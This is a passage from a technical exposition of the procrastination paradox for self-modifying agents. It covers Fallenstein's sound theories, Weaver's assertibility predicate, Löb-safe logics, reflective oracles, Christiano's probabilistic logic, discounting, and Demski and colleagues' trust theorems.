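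Consistency is enough for some goals. One example is "do not destroy the world", read as the claim that the world still exists at every time t, if a computer can check the claim for any given t. If the claim were false, the world would be gone at some time, and $F_{n+1}$ could prove this by a finite computation. A consistent $F_{n+1}$ therefore can't prove the claim if it is false. Since $F_n$ proves that $F_{n+1}$ is consistent, it can also prove that any claim of this form, which logicians call $\Pi_1$, is true if $F_{n+1}$ proves it. As long as a finite check can also settle whether the agent took a given action, an agent with such a goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on forever.

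Pressing a button at some time is the opposite kind of goal. If nobody ever presses, no finite check can reveal it, because somebody might still press later. As the Procrastination Theorem shows, a consistent theory can therefore prove that somebody will press when nobody does, and an agent that uses $F_n$ can't rely on its successor's proof. This resembles the earlier division between costs, which an agent may rightly postpone forever, and rewards, which it has to collect. Agents that used Fallenstein's theories in the button problem would at least not all wait, because the theories are sound.

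The sequence also escapes the limit on finite hierarchies in another way. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which can fall only finitely many times. So although each $F_n$ proves slightly more than $F_{n+1}$, all of Fallenstein's theories from some point on have the same ordinal. An agent that starts there can have an endless line of successors about as strong as itself.

### Assertible instead of true

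Weaver keeps the theories the same and changes the condition under which an agent may act. If M may act when it proves A, its designers could also let it act when it proves that A is provable. That would solve the problem with the assistant. It would not help if M proves "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, even though either half would justify the action.

M may also be able to prove that it could prove A(n) for each number n, without being able to prove that A(n) is true for all n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always infer the second statement from the first, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory S of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) mean that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Then S proves that each A(n) is provable in S, because if n is not such a code, a mechanical check shows it, and if n is one, S is inconsistent and proves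 everything, including A(n). If S could infer from this that A(n) is true for all n, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms include the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the converse, that if A is assertible, then A. The converse would produce a contradiction through a sentence L that means "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first principle and not assertible by its own meaning, so L is false. By the converse, L is then not assertible. But this is what L means, so L would also be true.

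Weaver adds the predicate to a theory S, and the resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system does not prove that its theorems are true. Weaver then shows, reasoning from outside the system, that if S is sound, the system never proves a false sentence A of arithmetic, nor that A is assertible, nor that it is assertible that A is assertible, and so on. Designers can therefore let M act on a proof of an arithmetic sentence or a proof of any of these assertibility statements about it.

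Suppose every agent in the line uses Weaver's system and waits if it can prove that "a later agent will press" is assertible. Agent 1 considers agent 2. If agent 2 waits, the system proves that a later press is assertible. All the system's theorems are assertible, so it is assertible that a later press is assertible. Agent 1 needs a proof with one "assertible", but this argument gives it one with two. Each handover adds another, and no axiom removes it, so the reasoning that made every agent wait fails. Weaver's theorem gives a stronger guarantee. "A later agent will press" is a sentence of arithmetic, so if an agent waits because it has proved this sentence assertible, a later agent will press.

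The guarantee comes from the designers, though. An agent inside the system can't prove that its rule for acting is safe, because that would imply that the system is consistent, and the agent can prove only that the system's consistency is assertible. An agent that required a proof that its successor's actions lead to the goal would still not get one.

### Is the reasoning simply invalid?

Many people in online discussions of the paradox don't find it puzzling. They reason that nobody presses the button because each agent passes the job to the next and the chain has no base case, like a computer program that only calls itself. On this view, the agents have made an elementary mistake about recursion, which can't occur if the relation between agents and successors is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. A finite universe would ensure that. In an infinite universe,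 the first agent could build in a countdown, say from a million, that each successor must lower by one. Others add that plenty of reasoning methods fail on infinite problems, which real agents are unlikely to face.

The objection is right about finite lines of agents. If the agents know which of them is last, a consistent theory causes no trouble here, even if it is unsound. The last agent can prove that nobody follows it, so its theory cannot also prove that a later agent will press.

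But none of the agents in the endless line makes an invalid inference. Agent i's proof is short, and every step follows from the axioms of $T_i$. It refers only to what $T_{i+1}$ proves, not to an infinite chain of successors. The fault lies in the axiom that $T_{i+1}$ is sound, and agent i can't discover the fault by looking for a contradiction because there isn't one. A person looking at the whole line sees immediately that some agent has to act, but the logic allows every agent to wait. The logic therefore leaves out something that people understand about such cases, and anyone who wants to rely on formal proofs for a self-modifying system would have to find out what that is.

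The missing base case also explains why the paradox resembles the earlier failures. For each i, somebody after agent i presses if and only if agent i + 1 presses or somebody after agent i + 1 does. We can satisfy all these conditions by answering "no" whenever asked whether a particular agent presses and "yes" whenever asked whether somebody later will. In the same way, the inflated values in Blackwell's gambling game satisfied Bellman's equation at every position without matching any actual reward. In both problems, a last step would rule out the wrong answers.

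A countdown has a last step, but someone has to choose its length, as with a finite horizon. If the agents wait whenever they can prove that a later one will press, a countdown from a million delays the press by about a million steps. A finite world also doesn't make unsound theories safe in general. The false sentence that $T_i$ proves is an arithmetic statement about an imaginary endless line, so it stays false even if the real world is finite. An agent that relies on $T_i$ for other purposes may encounter other false theorems.

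### Löb-safe logics

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines Löb's theorem outside formal arithmetic, in the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use for knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge, S5, assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and that if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. These assumptions imply that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it, which serves as line 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then φ", the proof works with "knows" in place of "proves". Since S5 assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, the agent ends up knowing every sentence, including false ones.

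KD45, the standard logic of belief, assumes that beliefs are consistent but not that they are true. Ahrenbach shows that it also fails, because the agent believes that its beliefs are consistent and therefore, by Löb's theorem, believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" sets of axioms for knowledge and belief together, which weaken the usual assumptions enough to block this argument.

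Defenders of the older logics can reply that these logics don't contain the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. Ahrenbach answers that people understand such sentences, and that common knowledge, which game theorists often add to these logics, is itself self-referential, because something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. But the definition of common knowledge doesn't produce a sentence like Löb's, which makes φ conditional on knowledge of that very sentence, and S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added. The argument that people and advanced machines can understand Löb's sentence directly is stronger.

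A logic that avoids Löb's obstacle would not by itself solve the button problem, because the proof of the Procrastination Theorem never uses Löb's theorem. The proof also works for beliefs as well as for proofs. If each agent believes that its successor's beliefs are true, knows its successor's rule for pressing, and draws the obvious conclusions, then it believes that somebody later will press, and it waits. No agent needs to trust its own beliefs or know what they are. A logic for endless lines of agents would therefore have to restrict trust in successors as well as trust in oneself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies tiling for agents that maximize expected utility, because Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

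## The paradox for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities avoids Löb's obstacle, but it can still leave the button to its successors. Each agent in the endless line waited because it trusted the next one, and an agent can also have that trust by thinking the next one will probably succeed. Researchers have tested this idea with reflective oracles, which let programs predict each other, and with a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, and found that both allow every agent to wait.

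### Predicting a program that predicts you

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two programs, each with the other's source code, choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. If their choices are deterministic, they also can't both predict each other perfectly, because whichever program was about to lose would foresee this and switch.

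A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle's answer O(M, p) must satisfy

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

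A program can ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to randomize in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all programs at once. Many such oracles can exist, and they may answer differently wherever the conditions leave a choice.

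An agent can use the oracle to maximize expected utility. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether a certain program returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, where the program is built to return 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}.$$

The agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. So it always takes the better action, and if the two are tied, the oracle's answer determines which one it takes.

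Taylor (jessicata, *Forum Digest*, 2015) notes that researchers have used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that is part of its own environment. Ordinary AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI is not computable. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit computable, but the assumption that all players in a game use the same one is hard to justify. The assumption is easier to accept for a series of agents that each build the next.

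### The button with an oracle

In the oracle version of the button problem, each agent has a utility of 1 if it or a later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Program $A_i$ returns 1 if agent i presses. Program $B_i$ is meant to return 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that these programs return 1.

$B_i$ can't run all the later agents, because it would never finish if none of them pressed. Instead, it uses the oracle to produce a random bit with the same distribution as "$A_i$ or $B_{i+1}$ returns 1". It narrows down this probability by repeated halving, and after each question it stops with probability 1/2 and returns the latest answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the probability is 1/3, for example, the oracle answers no when asked whether it exceeds 1/2, yes for 1/4, no for 3/8, yes for 5/16 and so on. $B_i$ then returns 1 with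 probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3. This takes two questions on average.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so

$$b_i = 1 - (1 - a_i)(1 - b_{i+1}).$$

For agent i, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth $b_{i+1}$. The agent must therefore press if $b_{i+1} < 1$ and may do either if $b_{i+1} = 1$.

If $b_{i+1}$ is less than 1, agent i presses, so $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 1$. If $b_{i+1}$ is 1, then $b_i$ is also 1, whatever agent i does. So $b_i = 1$ for every i. Every agent then faces a tie, so the conditions don't restrict any $a_i$, and all of them can be 0. In that case, for every step, the oracle assigns a probability of 1 to a press at some later step, although no agent ever presses.

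Other oracles make the agents press. If every agent presses with probability 1/100, some agent is certain to press eventually, and all the $b_i$ are correct. If agent i presses with probability $2^{-i}$, the chance that any agent ever presses is only about 71 percent, but $b_1$ is still 1. The conditions allow all of these cases.

Each answer correctly describes the program in the question. $B_{57}$ returns 1 because $B_{58}$ does, and $B_{58}$ returns 1 because $B_{59}$ does. Because there is no last agent, the chain never has to reach a press.

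We could replace $B_i$ with a program that runs the agents one after another and returns 1 when it finds a press, but this doesn't help either. If nobody presses, the program runs forever, and Fallenstein and colleagues' conditions for programs that may not stop let the oracle treat it as certain to return 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that agents using a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If nobody presses the button in the real game, the agents are not in equilibrium, since any of them could raise its utility from 0 to 1 by pressing. The theorem doesn't apply to this game because it requires finitely many players and a program that computes the result from their actions, and no program can read infinitely many actions and then stop.

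### Why a rule for ties is not enough

An obvious repair is to make the agents press whenever pressing and waiting are tied. In the problem as stated, agent 1 would then press immediately. But suppose that when an agent presses, this reduces its reward by 0.01. Agent $i$ must then press if $b_{i+1}$ is below 0.99 and wait if it is above.

No $b_i$ can be below 0.99. If one were, $b_{i+1}$ would be no higher, so agent i would have to press, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1. So no agent is forced to press, and everyone waiting is still consistent with every $b_i$ being 1, where there are no ties and a rule for ties has no effect. At most one agent in the line can have any chance of pressing. If agent 50 might press, $b_{50}$ is above 0.99, and so are all the earlier values, so agents 1 to 49 must wait.

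We could instead require each $b_i$ to be the true probability that agent i or a later agent presses. But with the penalty of 0.01, no set of probabilities would be consistent. If a later press were always certain, every agent would wait, so nobody would press. Otherwise, the chance of a later press would shrink towards 0 along the line, so every agent from some point on would press. That would make a later press certain, which is a contradiction.

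This requirement fails because the true probability jumps at infinity, just as the value of waiting longer and longer did with Hutter's button. Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof needs conditions that still hold in the limit, and the true probability of a press doesn't meet them. The equation connecting each $b_i$ to the next does hold in the limit, but it allows false answers.

### Christiano's probabilistic logic

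Reflective oracles grew out of a logic that Christiano and three colleagues proposed in 2013. The logic assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. Under its reflection principle, if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies in that range.

For example, let L be the sentence "the probability of L is below 1/2". If L's probability were below 1/2, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, so L would have probability 1. If L's probability were above 1/2, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, so L would have probability 0. L's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the principle makes the logic assign probability 1 to the claim that L's probability is within any given margin of 1/2, however small, but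 not to any claim about which side of 1/2 it is on.

A coherent assignment of probabilities that satisfies the reflection principle must still give probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies that principle.

Fallenstein and Soares, citing Fallenstein's 2014 report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, report that the logic is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". The oracle version of the proof expresses a future press recursively, by defining $B_i$ in terms of $B_{i+1}$. The paradox doesn't require this recursion, because the proof in the logic uses a direct statement that some later agent presses, and the agents still procrastinate.

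This is possible because the logic's probabilities for infinitely many separate cases need not sum to its probability that one of them occurs. It can assign probability 0 to a press at each particular step but probability 1 to a press at some step. It can do this by putting all its probability on nonstandard models like those in the Procrastination Theorem.

One suggestion from online discussions is to weaken the reflection principle so that the probability that the agent eventually presses the button can never exceed 1 − ε. Pressing now would then be better than waiting. It is unclear whether a useful principle of this kind exists. One participant recalled a proof by Christiano that a strong version is impossible for small ε, but didn't remember the details.

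### Making late actions matter less

Another proposal is to allow only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. Discounting does this, and it also removes the false promises. Suppose that a press is worth 1 to an agent if it happens now and $\gamma^n$ if it happens n steps later. If nobody presses, the value that the oracle assigns to waiting has to satisfy

$$v_i = \gamma\, v_{i+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{i+n} = \frac{v_i}{\gamma^n}.$$

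A false promise now has to grow at every step. With γ = 0.99, a promise of 0.5 would exceed 1 after 69 steps, which is impossible because no press is worth more than 1. The promise can therefore only be 0, and then every agent would rather press.

The same is true if pressing carries a penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.05, one consistent arrangement has every sixth agent press if the button is still unpressed. The first five agents prefer to wait because even a press five steps later is worth about 0.951 to them, compared with 0.95 for pressing now. Agent 6 presses because the next press, six steps later, would be worth only about 0.941.

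Fallenstein and Soares show how discounting also helps agents that use proofs. Their agents have a default action f and take another action a only if they can prove that it is at least as good. Let $u_a(t)$ and $u_f(t)$ be the expected utilities at step t after each action, all between 0 and 1. With discount weights $\gamma_t$ that have a finite sum, a is at least as good as f exactly when

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_t\, u_a(t) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T'} \gamma_t\, u_f(t) \qquad \text{for all } T \text{ and } T'.$$

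The second sum is the most that a could still gain after step T. If a is worse than f, some finite T and T' are enough to show it. When the utilities, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers, a computer can check each case, so the whole claim has the same form as "the world still exists at every time t". Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories lets each agent trust the next about claims of this form. Each agent in an endless line can therefore approve its successor without adopting an unsound theory. If the default is to press the button now and delay lowers the value of pressing, no agent in the line can prove that waiting is as good.

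The objection to this restriction is that some goals extend over an unlimited future. In an online discussion, one researcher asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilization that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. A continuous utility function implies that there is. With a yearly discount factor of 0.999999, for example, a civilization that flourishes for 4.6 million years and then disappears has 99 percent of the value of one that flourishes forever. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this period longer, but it is still finite. The restriction therefore excludes the goal of someone who thinks that no finite period comes close. It is harder to defend as a general principle of rationality than as a designer's choice for a particular task.

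### Successors that may fail

An agent may also have a reason to press now if its successors are unreliable. Suppose the line of agents has a 0.1 percent chance of ending at each step. Waiting is then worth at most 0.999, so agent 1 presses at once. The risk works like discounting with γ = 0.999, as it does for a single agent with an uncertain lifetime.

If failures are temporary, however, waiting remains as good as pressing. Suppose every later agent tries to press but fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. One of them will still succeed with probability 1, so the agents can again all wait, each expecting a later agent to press.

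One proposal from online discussions models agents that choose imperfectly. An agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

$$w \cdot e^{\alpha U},$$

where w is the action's starting weight, U is its expected utility and α measures how rational the agent is. The hope was that such an agent would generally defer to a more rational successor, but would press the button at some point because the successor might not.

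If the starting weights are equal and pressing carries no penalty, every agent presses with a probability of at least 1/2, because pressing is never worse than waiting. Some agent therefore presses with probability 1, usually within a few steps. Unreliable successors don't fully explain why agents press, because a later press is certain, so waiting is worth as much as pressing. Agents press only because they choose at random between equal options.

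Random choice does prevent false beliefs. If each agent presses with probability at least q, then

$$1 - b_i \;\le\; (1-q)(1 - b_{i+1}) \;\le\; (1-q)^n \qquad \text{for every } n,$$

so $b_i$ must be 1, and this time it is true.

The delay can still be very long if pressing carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 and α = 1,000, each agent presses with probability $1/(1 + e^{10})$, so the average wait is about 22,000 steps. With α = 2,000, it is about 485 million steps. In this model, more rational agents take longer to press the button, and in the limit of perfect rationality no agent presses it.

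### Trust between expected-utility agents

Demski and colleagues analyze trust without using proofs or oracles. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. They study updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy with the highest expected utility. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if utility depends only on outward behaviour. For every such policy, another produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so the two have the same expected utility. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and never has to rely on a later choice that it can't predict.

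An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate its choices. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now and misses the $10. The paper's second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action.

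A UDT 1.0 agent can satisfy that assumption and still procrastinate. This happens if the agent wants somebody to press a button at some step, wrongly expects to press it later, and breaks ties in favour of waiting. Pressing and waiting then both have an expected utility of 1 at every step, so the assumption holds. The agent doesn't want to modify itself, as the theorem predicts, and it never presses the button. A UDT 1.1 agent would press it, because it compares whole policies and never pressing has a utility of 0. With Hutter's original button, however, UDT 1.1 has no best policy.

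In the third theorem of Demski and colleagues, the agent knows its decision rule but not which actions the rule will produce. The theorem requires the agent's estimate of the value of its future choice to be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation and can't force any further modification. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an endless line of agents in which each builds the next.

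The first two theorems don't cover every infinite chain of self-modifications either. They assume that replacing self-modifications one by one with the behaviour they produce converges to a definite policy, which rules out loops that never settle. Demski and colleagues think later work can relax the limits in the third theorem, but expect some to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether an infinite chain of self-modifications was a good idea, because it won't see the result at any finite time.

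They also note that the third theorem needs agents that can assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, and suggest Christiano's logic as a framework for this. But agents that use this logic can procrastinate, so adopting it would not by itself extend the theorem to an endless sequence of agents that reliably press the button.
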